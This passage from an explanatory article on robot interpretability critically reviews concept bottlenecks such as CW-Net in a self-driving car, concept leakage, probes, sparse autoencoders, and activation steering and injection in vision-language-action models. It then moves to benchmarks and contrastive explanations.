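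Picking the examples by hand takes time and expertise. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, automate this step. They run the trained agent and train a small network to group its internal states by action. For each group, they learn a representative point and use the recorded state nearest to it as the example. On standard simulated tasks, their method performed as well as PW-Net with hand-picked examples. An earlier attempt to learn the examples and the task together had done noticeably worse than the original agent.

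An example needs no agreed vocabulary, but the viewer has to guess how it resembles the current situation. If the kitchen arm's display shows a demonstration with a mug on a blue cloth, the cloth may be the similarity. A concept identifies the similarity, but someone has to label that concept across the training data.

### A bottleneck inside a self-driving car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, put a concept bottleneck into a real car. They call the design the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, and describe it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, published in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

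The planner they started from takes as input a description of the scene as a set of objects, not camera images. Separate perception software produces this description from the sensor data. A scene encoder, *H*, condenses it into a list of numbers. A trajectory generator, *G*, generates 146 candidate paths, of which 143 come from a fixed recipe for smooth paths along the route and three from a network that predicts how traffic will move. Another encoder, *E*, combines the scene with each candidate path into another list of numbers, *z*. A reward layer, *R*, scores each *z* by how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do, and the car follows the path with the highest score. The planner was trained on 80 hours of expert driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from what people did instead of starting with one.

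CW-Net replaces the last step. Where the original planner computed the reward of path *i* directly, CW-Net computes it through a concept classifier, *C*, and a new reward layer, *R′*:

$$r_i = R(z_i) \quad\longrightarrow\quad r'_i = R'(C(z_i))$$

The researchers froze everything before this point and trained only *C* and *R′*. They trained *C* to match human-readable labels of driving situations and, at the same time, *R′* to rank highest the path the original planner would have picked. The labels included "close to another vehicle" (CLOSE, within 3 metres), "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV) and "close to cyclist" (BIKE). One version used eight concepts and 500,000 scenes, and the other used ten concepts and 3 million scenes.

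*R′* receives nothing except concept scores, so any preference for one path over another has to come from them. Take an invented, stripped-down *R′* with two scores, *A* for "approaching stopped vehicle" and *S* for "stopped", which computes

$$r' = S\,(2A - 1)$$

Suppose *A* is 0.8 for every path, while *S* is 0.9 for a path that halts and 0.1 for one that continues. The halting path earns 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the continuing path 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the car halts. If an engineer overwrites *A* with 0.2, the rewards become −0.54 and −0.06 and the car drives on, so *A* is a cause of the stop inside this network. The real *R′* is a small neural network that combines its inputs in less obvious ways, so a display of the concept scores shows which scores went into the decision but not how they were weighed.

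### Good driving, poor labels

On nuPlan, a large benchmark of recorded driving, the car's scores with CW-Net differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure. Concept detection was much weaker. On scenes kept out of training, mean precision, the share of a concept's activations that were correct, was 23%, and mean recall, the share of real cases detected, was 77%. The mean F1 score, which is high only when both precision and recall are high, was 0.31 out of 1.

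Scores for individual concepts varied widely around the average. The concept for driving slowly had an F1 of 0.82, while BIKE's was close to zero. In the preprint of the same title, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) report precision of only 0.10 for CLOSE and 0.20 for ASV, two concepts that the road tests relied on. These figures don't support the claim in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

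### Three surprises on the test track

The researchers took the car to a private track with a safety driver at the wheel and a dashboard that showed the concept scores as percentages. They set only a rough plan for each day and waited for the car to do something odd. When it did, the driver thought aloud before and after looking at the scores.

In the first case the car kept stopping shortly before a zone where passengers get in and out. The driver blamed the zone, but CLOSE was high, which suggested that the parked cars beside the road were the cause. The driver took over, moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. CLOSE fell, and the car set off.

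This is a good investigation, but it is not evidence for the bottleneck. According to a note in the paper's methods, the CLOSE tests used a different design, in which the concept classifier runs in parallel with the original reward layer. The scores in that design are an after-the-fact explanation, which Koh and colleagues warned could be overwritten without effect. The support for the explanation comes from the driver's test, but moving a car away from parked vehicles may also have changed its position relative to the zone.

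The second case did use the bottleneck. At another spot, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the reason. ASV peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with nearly the same rise in ASV and loss of speed. The two pairs of curves differed by 7.37 and 1.6 on a measure whose average for unrelated events was above 200.

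Removing the cone ruled out the driver's theory but did not show what triggered ASV. Kenny and colleagues plausibly suggest that the planner matched the place to training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but they don't identify which feature of the road produced the match. A driver who knew only about ASV could expect another stop at that spot but would have trouble guessing where else the car might stop.

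In the third case, the car approached a cyclist and stopped safely every time, but BIKE stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system had braked because a collision was imminent.

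The driver was right to be cautious, but MIT News overstates the case when it says the concept scores revealed the faulty configuration. The low score was a reason for suspicion, and the engineers found the cause by examining the planner's inputs. BIKE's F1 was near zero, so a low score might have meant only that the classifier was bad at recognizing cyclists. A planner could also take cyclists into account through another unit, such as the one for pedestrians, while BIKE's score stayed low.

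### What the human studies measured

Three online studies tested whether other people would change their minds as the drivers had. The earliest, with 120 people, appears in Kenny and colleagues' preprint but not in the *Nature* paper. It measured how much participants agreed with the safety driver's original, mistaken belief about why the car had acted. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. This difference reflects a change in belief about one event, not how well people drive, intervene or predict.

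Such a shift doesn't show that the explanation is correct. The preprint describes a fourth case, which the researchers dropped because the fault turned out to lie in the trajectory generator, a part of the planner that the concepts don't cover. The explanation had changed participants' beliefs in that case too, so they evidently found it plausible even though it missed the real cause.

In the second study, in *Nature*, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched recordings of the three track events. They chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something were different, and rated their confidence. Then they watched the same recording with concept scores and answered again. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved in their choice of reason, counting those who kept the same answer but became more confident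 in a correct one or less confident in a wrong one. Those who improved also tended to improve in their predictions.

Nobody in this study watched the recording twice without the scores, so some of the change could come from seeing it again, or from assuming that a newly displayed percentage must matter. For the parked cars and the cone, the display also suggested the reason that counted as correct.

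In the third study, Kenny and colleagues recorded CW-Net's scores on public roads in Las Vegas and showed 99 people 12 clips, six surprising and six routine. Of these people, 51 saw concept scores, and a control group of 48 saw the car's speed and steering. After each clip the screen went black and participants answered six yes-or-no questions, four about what the car was perceiving, one about why it behaved as it did, and one about what it would do if the situation changed.

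| Questions about | Surprising clips | Routine clips |
|---|---|---|
| What the car takes in | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why it behaves as it does | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What it would do if something changed | 0.61 | −0.14 |

Each figure is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and positive values favour the concept scores. The gains on the surprising clips are large, but the smallest is for prediction, which matters most to a driver. The largest gain, on questions about what the car perceives, is less impressive than it looks, because the concept scores put something close to the answer on the screen.

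Kenny and colleagues conclude that the concept scores did no significant harm on routine clips. But if displaying the scores made no difference, a gap as large as −0.51 between groups of this size would occur about 1% of the time. The gap misses significance only after the standard correction for multiple tests, so the study can't rule out that concept scores make ordinary driving harder to understand.

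For safety, a human drove the car in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background, and the researchers picked moments when the human happened to drive as the planner would have. So participants who answered "Why is the car doing that?" were judging a movement the planner had not produced. The clips show realistic traffic, but they can't show whether the scores explained the car's movement.

None of the three studies put participants in a moving car. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept on their project page and say there that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages.

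### How far the claim of faithfulness reaches

Kenny and colleagues call the concepts "causally faithful" because they are the only input to the final reward layer. In the bottleneck version, that is true of the units but not necessarily of their names. "The car stopped because unit 6 was high" follows from how the network is wired. To support the explanation "the car stopped because it detected a stopped vehicle", unit 6 must also mean what its label says, but its precision was 0.20, so most of the times it fired there was no stopped vehicle. Training makes *R′* respond to the classifier's values whether or not they are accurate.

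The researchers argue in reply that a badly separated concept can itself expose a fault. If the scores for red and green traffic lights hardly differ, the planner may have learned too little about traffic lights, which could be why the car fails to stop. They also expect better-trained planners to separate concepts more cleanly. The first point is a good one for engineers, who can check for such a fault. A driver can't, because the dashboard looks the same whether the planner has mistaken an empty road for a stopped car or the classifier has attached the wrong label to some other reason for braking.

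The claim also covers only the last step of the decision, because the planner receives a scene that perception software has already interpreted. If that software reports a plastic bag as a stopped car, the planner may brake and ASV may correctly rise, but nothing on the display would point to the bag. The preprint acknowledges that CW-Net cannot explain why a concept fired. The trajectory generator leaves a similar gap, since *R′* can only rank the paths it receives. If none of the 146 is good, the concept scores for the chosen path explain why it ranked above the others, but not why the car had no better option.

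Other systems can still overrule the planner after it has chosen a path. In the cyclist test described in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account, no concept triggered the braking. This contradicts the article's claim that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". To explain what the car did, and not only what the planner chose, the dashboard would also need to show when the backup system had taken over.

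### Scores that carry more than their names

Even when a concept is predicted with perfect accuracy, its score can contain information that its label doesn't. The label is only yes or no, but the score is a number with many decimal places, and the second part of the network can use that extra detail for other purposes. Researchers call this leakage.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and every 5 from a collection of handwritten digits that was half odd and half even. They trained one network to score two concepts, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", for which the right answer was now always no. Then they trained a second network to tell odd from even using only those two scores. If the scores had carried no information beyond those answers, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was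 right 69% of the time.

The extra information comes from how close each "no" score is to zero. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might score 0.02 for "4" where a 0 scores 0.001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the second network can learn from the difference. The first network wasn't trained to pass this information on, because it had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced.

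Training both parts together adds such a push. In another of their experiments, the right answer depended on three independent facts, but the network had units for only two. The true labels of those two facts are enough for a score of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.999 because the units named after those two facts also encoded the third.

CW-Net has continuous scores and trains both parts together. The number of paths it ranks is another reason to suspect that it leaks. In its eight-concept version, correct labels could describe a path in at most 72 ways: three directions, times three speeds (stopped, slow or neither), times yes or no for each of the three remaining concepts. But *R′* has to rank 146 paths, so many would tie if it used only the labels. CW-Net drives almost exactly like the original planner, so *R′* very probably depends on fine differences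 between scores that no label describes. Kenny and colleagues report no test for this.

Leakage is easy to miss because it does not make a network perform worse, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes. The paper proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the answer and checks whether the network's scores for them predict the answer better than their true labels do. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the network. The shuffled labels contain no information about any image, so a network that still gets the answers right must be using information that the labels did not supply. In this test, one existing design leaked strongly through its continuous scores, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

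### Removing leakage, or living with it

One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the second part receives it. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on artificial data whose concepts were designed to be useless. In CW-Net, it would probably bring back the ties. Mahinpei and colleagues add that rounding is not guaranteed to work, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry much information about an image.

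Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the problem to the training objective. Ordinary training requires each unit to encode its concept but does not prevent it from encoding other information, so a unit could in principle encode the whole image. To fix this, they predict each unit's value from the true concept label alone during training, and penalise the network for the distance between that prediction and the actual value. Two images with the same label then produce roughly the same value, whatever else differs between them.

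Other designers think trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With 22 attributes for the bird photographs, a network designed not to leak identified 48% of the birds correctly, while one with 500 extra unlabelled units identified 73%. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the list leaves out and stays separate from the part of each unit that an edit changes. He encourages this by also training the network on cases where every listed concept has its correct value, which teaches it to respond to corrections.

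The resulting network does seem to use its concepts sensibly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the leaky network and in the non-leaky one. On average, the two networks shared 4.31 of the five. Two non-leaky networks that differ only in their random starting point share about as many (4.45). Without the special training, the leaky network shared 2.01 with the non-leaky one.

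This is a strong argument for accepting leakage where accuracy matters most, since few people would want a car that drives worse so that its explanations can be clearer. It is weaker as a defence of the explanation. The output of a truly non-leaky network depends only on the listed concepts, so the list accounts for the output, however bad it is, although Espinosa Zarlenga holds that even such a network can't fully explain its predictions when the list is incomplete. The leaky network's output also depends on 500 unlabelled numbers, and a person reading the 22 scores can't tell when those numbers determined the result.

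Kenny and colleagues suggest that CW-Net's approach could extend to vision-language-action models. Most of these models produce a movement directly instead of ranking candidates, so the wrapper would need some redesign, and somebody would have to label robot demonstrations with concepts. Suppose an engineer did this for the kitchen arm, with units for "mug in view", "bowl in view" and "instruction names the mug". If the arm took the bowl while "mug in view" was near zero, misperception would be the likely cause. If all three scores were high, the engineer could set "instruction names the mug" to zero and run the arm again. An unchanged movement would suggest that the instruction had not influenced the movement through that unit. A memorised movement would be harder to detect, because that would require a concept such as "resembles a training scene in which the bowl was the target", which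 an engineer would be unlikely to include before seeing the arm make the mistake.

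## Reading and changing the network's internal activity

A concept bottleneck requires engineers to choose the concepts in advance and retrain part of the network. Researchers can also study a finished network without retraining it, by recording its activations during a rollout. A probe tests whether some fact can be predicted from those activations. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into parts that people may be able to name. In an intervention, researchers change the activations to see what the robot then does.

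A VLA processes its input in layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, often a thousand or more long, for every image patch, word and planned movement, then passes the lists on. Several recent VLAs, including π0.5, divide this work between two connected networks. A vision-language network handles the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, produces the movements.

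### Reading a fact with a probe

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations *x* at one layer, and note the fact they care about each time, such as the height of the hand. They then choose weights *W* and a constant *b* so that

$$\hat{\xi} = W^\top x + b$$

comes as close as possible to the true heights, and test the result on inputs they held back. If such a simple sum predicts the height well, the activations must contain the height in an accessible form, because the probe can compute so little by itself.

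In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four VLAs and scored them with R², the share of a quantity's variation that the predictions account for. R² ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for the position of the hand, but the robot's next movement was much harder to predict. Most of these models receive readings from the robot's own body, so the high scores for position may only show that the models pass those readings along.

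A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it reads. Suppose a layer in the kitchen arm's network holds just two numbers. The first is the bowl's position, and the second is 1 if the instruction names the mug and 0 if it doesn't. The next layer sets the movement to twice the first number. A probe can detect perfectly whether the instruction names the mug, but the arm would move the same way whatever the instruction was. An engineer has to change the second number and watch the arm to discover this.

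Grant and colleagues got a similar result with π0.5. A probe could classify the type of instruction the robot had received, such as ordinary or negated, with 99.3% accuracy. But when they told the robot not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe finds only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns without any labels. It is needed because a single activation usually takes part in many patterns at once, so looking at activations one by one reveals little. In the version Grant and colleagues trained, the autoencoder computes

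$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W^\top z + b$$

where *h* is one list of activations and *W* is a table of learned weights. The list *z* is four or eight times as long as *h*, but TopK keeps only its 64 largest entries and sets the others to zero. From those 64 numbers the autoencoder builds *ĥ*, a reconstruction of *h*, and training makes the two as similar as possible. Each entry of *z* is called a feature. Since only 64 of several thousand features can be active at once, training favours features that each capture a common pattern.

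Researchers still have to work out what each feature stands for. With a language model, they can collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and if they all mention cups, "cups" is a reasonable name. They can also calculate which output words the feature makes more likely. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that neither method works well for robots, because a robot outputs movements and takes many steps to do anything a person would recognise. If a feature is active while the hand carries a bowl down to a plate, the video fits "moving down", "holding the bowl" and "about to let go" equally well.

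Training data can make a feature's name even less certain. Grant and colleagues point out that when an object is always in the same place, any feature that responds to the object could also be responding to the place. They matched features to 79 concepts by comparing how active each feature was in tasks with and without the concept. The best feature for "open" distinguished, with 100% accuracy, the two tasks that involve opening something from the other eight in its group. This is weak support for the name, because with only ten tasks, a feature that merely recognised those two scenes would do just as well.

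Jin and colleagues reduce the manual work by starting from the robot's behaviour. Their program picks out key moments in the hand's path, groups similar moments from different rollouts into events, and looks for features whose activity changes at those events. A separate AI model then writes a short description of each event, such as releasing an object. This describes the event rather than the features, and Jin and colleagues accept that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts features into categories without naming them. People check a sample of the features, and a trained classifier sorts the rest using measures such as how often and for how long each feature is active.

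### Accurate reconstructions, failed rollouts

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately and still lose information the robot needs. Researchers test for this by replacing the activations with the reconstruction and letting the robot run. Grant and colleagues ran this test on π0.5, which plans 50 movements at once. Their autoencoder averaged the activations over all 50 positions and gave each position the same reconstruction. R² was above 0.95, but average success on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. When each position had its own reconstruction, average success was 81.3%.

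Averaging removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. For example, if a value is +1 at one position and −1 at another, the average is 0, and even a perfect reconstruction of that average can't recover the original values.

This warning applies to some models more than others. Averaging made almost no difference to SmolVLA, a small VLA, and X-VLA did better with it. The way researchers put the reconstruction back also matters. When Grant and colleagues kept the original activations and added only the edit, averaging no longer stopped three of the models from working. They did not try this with averaged features on π0.5.

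Jin and colleagues found a similar failure without averaging. In the middle of OpenVLA, their autoencoder accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the activations, yet success fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong value, and the errors build up during the rollout. π0.5 outputs continuous numbers, and its success stayed above 95% at every layer they tested.

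### Silencing and steering features

The simplest intervention on a feature is to set it to zero. Jin and colleagues did this one feature at a time, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. In OpenVLA, zeroing features linked to events reduced the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%, while zeroing random features had almost no effect, so their method had found features that the policy depends on.

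The π0.5 results are weaker evidence of what the features mean. Silencing single features in the vision-language network had little effect, while silencing almost any top-ranked feature in the action expert brought success close to zero. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, silencing a feature chosen on one task harmed performance about as much on a different task. So a feature found while the kitchen arm reaches for a mug may be one the arm needs for any movement.

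Amplifying a feature can change how the robot does a task without making it fail. Jin and colleagues found two features in π0.5 that, when amplified, made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 and 7.2 cm higher on average, and every trial still succeeded. But they had picked one of the two at random, so the result gives little support to their method of selecting features.

They also tested a real arm that they had trained to approach either red or yellow poker-style chips, varying the layout so that it could not succeed by repeating one path. Weakening selected features in the action expert's last layer left the hand farther from the chips named in the instruction. Results at earlier layers were noisier. The researchers kept the changes small because stronger ones could make the arm swing dangerously. They did not reliably control which colour it approached.

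Buurmeijer and colleagues steer with a probe instead. Suppose the probe predicts a value *ξ̂* that is below the minimum they want, *ξ*<sub>min</sub>. They add to the activations

$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat{\xi})\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

which is the smallest change that brings the prediction up to the minimum. For example, take activations (1, 2), weights (3, 4) and no constant. The probe predicts 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. To reach 16, the formula adds 5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8), and the new activations (1.6, 2.8) give 4.8 + 11.2 = 16. The formula guarantees the probe's prediction, but only a rollout can show whether the robot's behaviour changes too.

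It often did on a real arm running π0.5. Each figure below is the share of 50 rollouts in which the arm did what the researchers preferred.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified robot | Reworded instruction | Steered with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a full coffee mug by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

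These results are much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing the activations changed which object the arm picked up. They don't show that π0.5 has a concept of safety. The probe only had to distinguish rollouts that ended with the banana from those that ended with the fork, and "safe" was the researchers' description of the banana. The results also don't show that the unmodified robot compared the two objects, which it chose about equally often. The researchers counted a trial as successful once the arm handled the chosen object, and did not test whether it could finish the job with the blender or oven.

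### Injecting activations from another run

In a study first published in March 2026 and since revised, Grant and colleagues tested whether a VLA's activations represent a task or a particular movement. They recorded the activations from a successful rollout of task A. Then they put the robot in a different scene, told it to do task B, and replaced its activations with the recorded ones at every step. In π0.5, they did this in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. If the activations represent the task "pick up the bowl", the arm should reach for a bowl in the new scene, but if they represent a particular movement, it should go to where the bowl stood in the old one.

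The whole study covers five VLAs and more than 420,000 rollouts. It also includes ACT, a smaller policy that takes no instructions, as a control. To measure the effect of injection, the researchers compared the direction of the robot's movement with its movements in normal runs of A and B:

$$\Delta = \cos(a_{\text{injected}}, a_A) - \cos(a_{\text{injected}}, a_B)$$

The cosine is 1 for movements in the same direction, 0 for movements at right angles and −1 for movements in opposite directions, so a positive Δ means the robot moved more like A. Values of Δ between −0.05 and 0.05 count as ties and are excluded. The override rate is the share of the remaining comparisons that favour A.

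Leaving out ties can greatly raise the override rate. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, the robot moves more like A in 39, more like B in one, and ties exactly in 60. The override rate is then 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, although the robot moved more like A in only 39% of all comparisons. X-VLA's results are close to this example.

| Model | Episodes | Completed task B | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
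|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

GR00T's last figure is based on the hand's velocity rather than the commanded movement, so ties explain only part of the drop. ACT can't serve as a control because injection at the chosen point had no effect on its output.

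SmolVLA's 52.1% is also hard to compare with π0.5's figure. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two networks alternate, but in their injections they replaced only part of what each layer passes on. The 52.1% averages 78.6% for injection into the action expert and 25.6% for injection into the vision-language network.

For π0.5, the content of the recorded activations clearly matters, because random changes of the same size gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes, about what chance would produce. But the override rate is a crude measure of whether the robot followed A's path. In one test, it was still 87% when the researchers injected the recorded steps in shuffled order. When they compared the shapes of whole paths in 338 episodes, the injected run was closer to A in 87.0% of them. The figure was 98.5% when they compared the direction of movement.

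They repeated the experiment on a real arm, a UR10e, with π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. They used two of these tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking one block on another. Injection made the arm do the recorded task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. In the second direction, the arm often failed to grip the toy. The arm never switched tasks in 49 runs without injection, and it switched once in 48 runs with random changes.

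Then they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had stood during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper and released there. The gripper closed on empty air or, if another block was there, picked up that block instead.

### What injection shows about the unaltered robot

Grant and colleagues conclude that VLAs learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why they fail when objects move. The 50 out of 50 result is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because injection overwrites most of what the current camera image contributes. π0.5 builds each plan from random noise. In simulation, reusing the noise from the recorded run along with its activations reproduced the recorded movement exactly. The researchers reused the noise on the real arm too, so the arm was in effect playing back a recording. Even a policy that tracked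 objects perfectly would reach for the old position under this treatment if its last layers contained the finished movement.

Injection shows that the late layers of π0.5's action expert hold something closer to a movement than to a description of a task, but it can't show that the unaltered robot ignores where objects are. When the arm received the normal instruction without injection, it reached for the object in its new position.

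Another of their interventions is more informative because it leaves the robot's vision working. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and changed π0.5's activations only at the positions of those words, in an early layer of the vision-language network. With the filler alone, the robot completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes. Adding a single direction that represented the missing instruction raised this to 113. A random direction gave 6, and the real instruction gave 139. The camera was still guiding the hand, so the edit must have supplied a goal rather than a ready-made movement. Similar edits worked in four of the five VLAs, but only for tasks the robot could already do in that scene, and only when there was no competing instruction.

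### Whether VLAs use their instructions

If a few edited activations can replace an instruction, the instruction must affect what the robot does. Grant and colleagues found that the instruction matters most when the robot can't infer the task from the scene, as did the earlier tests with deleted instructions. Without the instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% in a group of LIBERO tasks with different objects to pick up, and from 92.6% to 5.8% in a group where all the tasks share one scene.

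Models also differ greatly on the same tasks. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96% of the time in the task group with different objects, while SmolVLA never did. Grant and colleagues conclude that all five models encode the instruction, but four of them give it less weight than the scene whenever the scene alone identifies the task. Fang and colleagues saw the same effect when robots were given no instruction. The grasps still clustered around the object the robot had learned to pick up in that scene.

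Grant and colleagues also suggest that π0.5 needs an object's name to start a task but doesn't use it to decide where to go. They found no significant difference in where the hand ended up when they changed only the name. Their suggestion can't be true in general, because π0.5 succeeds 92.6% of the time in the group where all tasks share a scene, so the words must be directing it to different places. It may treat a whole familiar instruction as a label for a learned behaviour, without linking each word to what it refers to. That would fit the earlier finding that π0.5 often responds to an altered instruction with a familiar behaviour.

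*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied which words in an instruction matter, using π0.5 and a newer GR00T model, N1.7. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instruction, replaced one layer's activations with those the original instruction would have produced, and measured how the error in the predicted movement changed. Swapping words such as "left" and "right" or deleting the whole instruction generally had large effects. Replacing an object's name with something not in the scene had little effect, and in GR00T it had hardly more effect than using a synonym.

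They measured error against the original demonstration, so the error would also grow if "left" were changed to "right" and the robot correctly went right. The results therefore show that words influence the robot's movement, but not that the robot understands them. The tests also used recorded data and did not let the robot act.

Most of the measurements used gradients to estimate the effect of restoring a layer, which is faster than actually restoring it. The estimates correlated closely with the real effects in GR00T (0.95) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.09). For directional words in π0.5, the estimated and real effects even had opposite signs. The ranking of words for π0.5 is therefore much less certain.

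In GR00T, swapping directional words changed the overall pattern of activations very little but had one of the largest estimated effects on the movement. So researchers can't judge how important information is by how much of the network's activity it takes up, just as they can't judge it by how easily a probe can read it.

### Moving objects and changing tasks

Perturbation benchmarks change the scene or the instruction without altering the network, so they test the policy that people would use. LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, separately varies object appearance, object position, instruction wording, the task and the surroundings. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) argues that the separate scores are more useful than one success rate because they distinguish a policy that can handle new colours from one that can reach for a new position.

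An average score can hide this difference, because a robot that repeats its training movements can do well on tests that change only the colours or wording. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that OpenVLA scores 0.52 out of 1 overall on LIBERO-PRO even though it solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks.

When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely, and π0.5 scored at most 0.38 in any group of tasks. The researchers also saw the arms reach for the objects' usual positions. This is better evidence of memorised positions than the injection experiments provide, because nobody had altered these networks. The low scores alone don't prove memorisation, since a robot might see a moved mug but be unable to plan a good path to it.

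It also seems to conflict with the result from the real arm, which found a block 10 to 15 cm from its usual place. Distance may explain some of the difference. When Zhou and colleagues moved objects progressively farther, π0.5 still succeeded some of the time at distances where OpenVLA and π0 always failed, but it failed too when the objects were farther away. It may be able to follow an object that has moved a short distance, but reach for familiar positions when the object has moved farther.

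How robust a VLA appears depends heavily on the benchmark. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 scores 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus, which also varies things like lighting, camera position and sensor noise. That paper's own model lost 21.3 percentage points when the layout of the objects changed. On LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 scores 0.53 overall. Its published score for changed tasks was 0.01, but it scored 0.26 in an independent evaluation that gave it the new instructions.

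VLAs probably memorise positions more because of narrow training data than because of an unavoidable flaw. LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations of each task, all in nearly the same layout, so a robot can succeed without learning to locate anything. Singh and Kanjilal, of the company Ragento, generated more than 130,000 simulated demonstrations with objects moved and rotated. They also gave their policy a list of visible objects and their positions, which a separate part of the system works out from the camera image. The policy scored 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO and succeeded in 86.5% of episodes when they moved the target object by 28 cm.

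To check whether the policy used the list, they shuffled the positions in it while leaving the camera images correct. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. If the kitchen arm had a list like this, an engineer could see whether the arm had located the mug before it took the bowl. The list would not fully explain the choice, because the policy also receives unlabelled numbers that summarise the image and the instruction.

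## Why this action and not another

Someone who asks why the arm picked up the bowl usually means "why the bowl instead of the mug?" *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who holds that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". A contrastive explanation gives only the factors that led the robot to take its action instead of the alternative the questioner had in mind.

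Comparing an action with an alternative can shorten its explanation considerably. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studies programs built from explicit beliefs and goals, gives the example of a cooking robot that mixes ingredients by hand. The full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and has no mixer. To explain why it didn't use a mixer, it only needs to say that it has none, because it would have had the same two goals either way. The alternative can also be something that actually happened. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes "Why the bowl rather than the mug?" from "Why the bowl today, when you took the mug yesterday?"

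In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) report an online study of 100 people in which contrastive explanations of a robot's plans improved understanding and trust and took less mental effort. But the people surveyed by Wachowiak and colleagues cared less about why-questions than about what a robot would do if something went wrong. Some of the methods below can also help answer that question.

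### Action values

Contrastive answers are easiest to compute when the robot gives every option a number. Many robots trained by reinforcement learning do this. The number is the action value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

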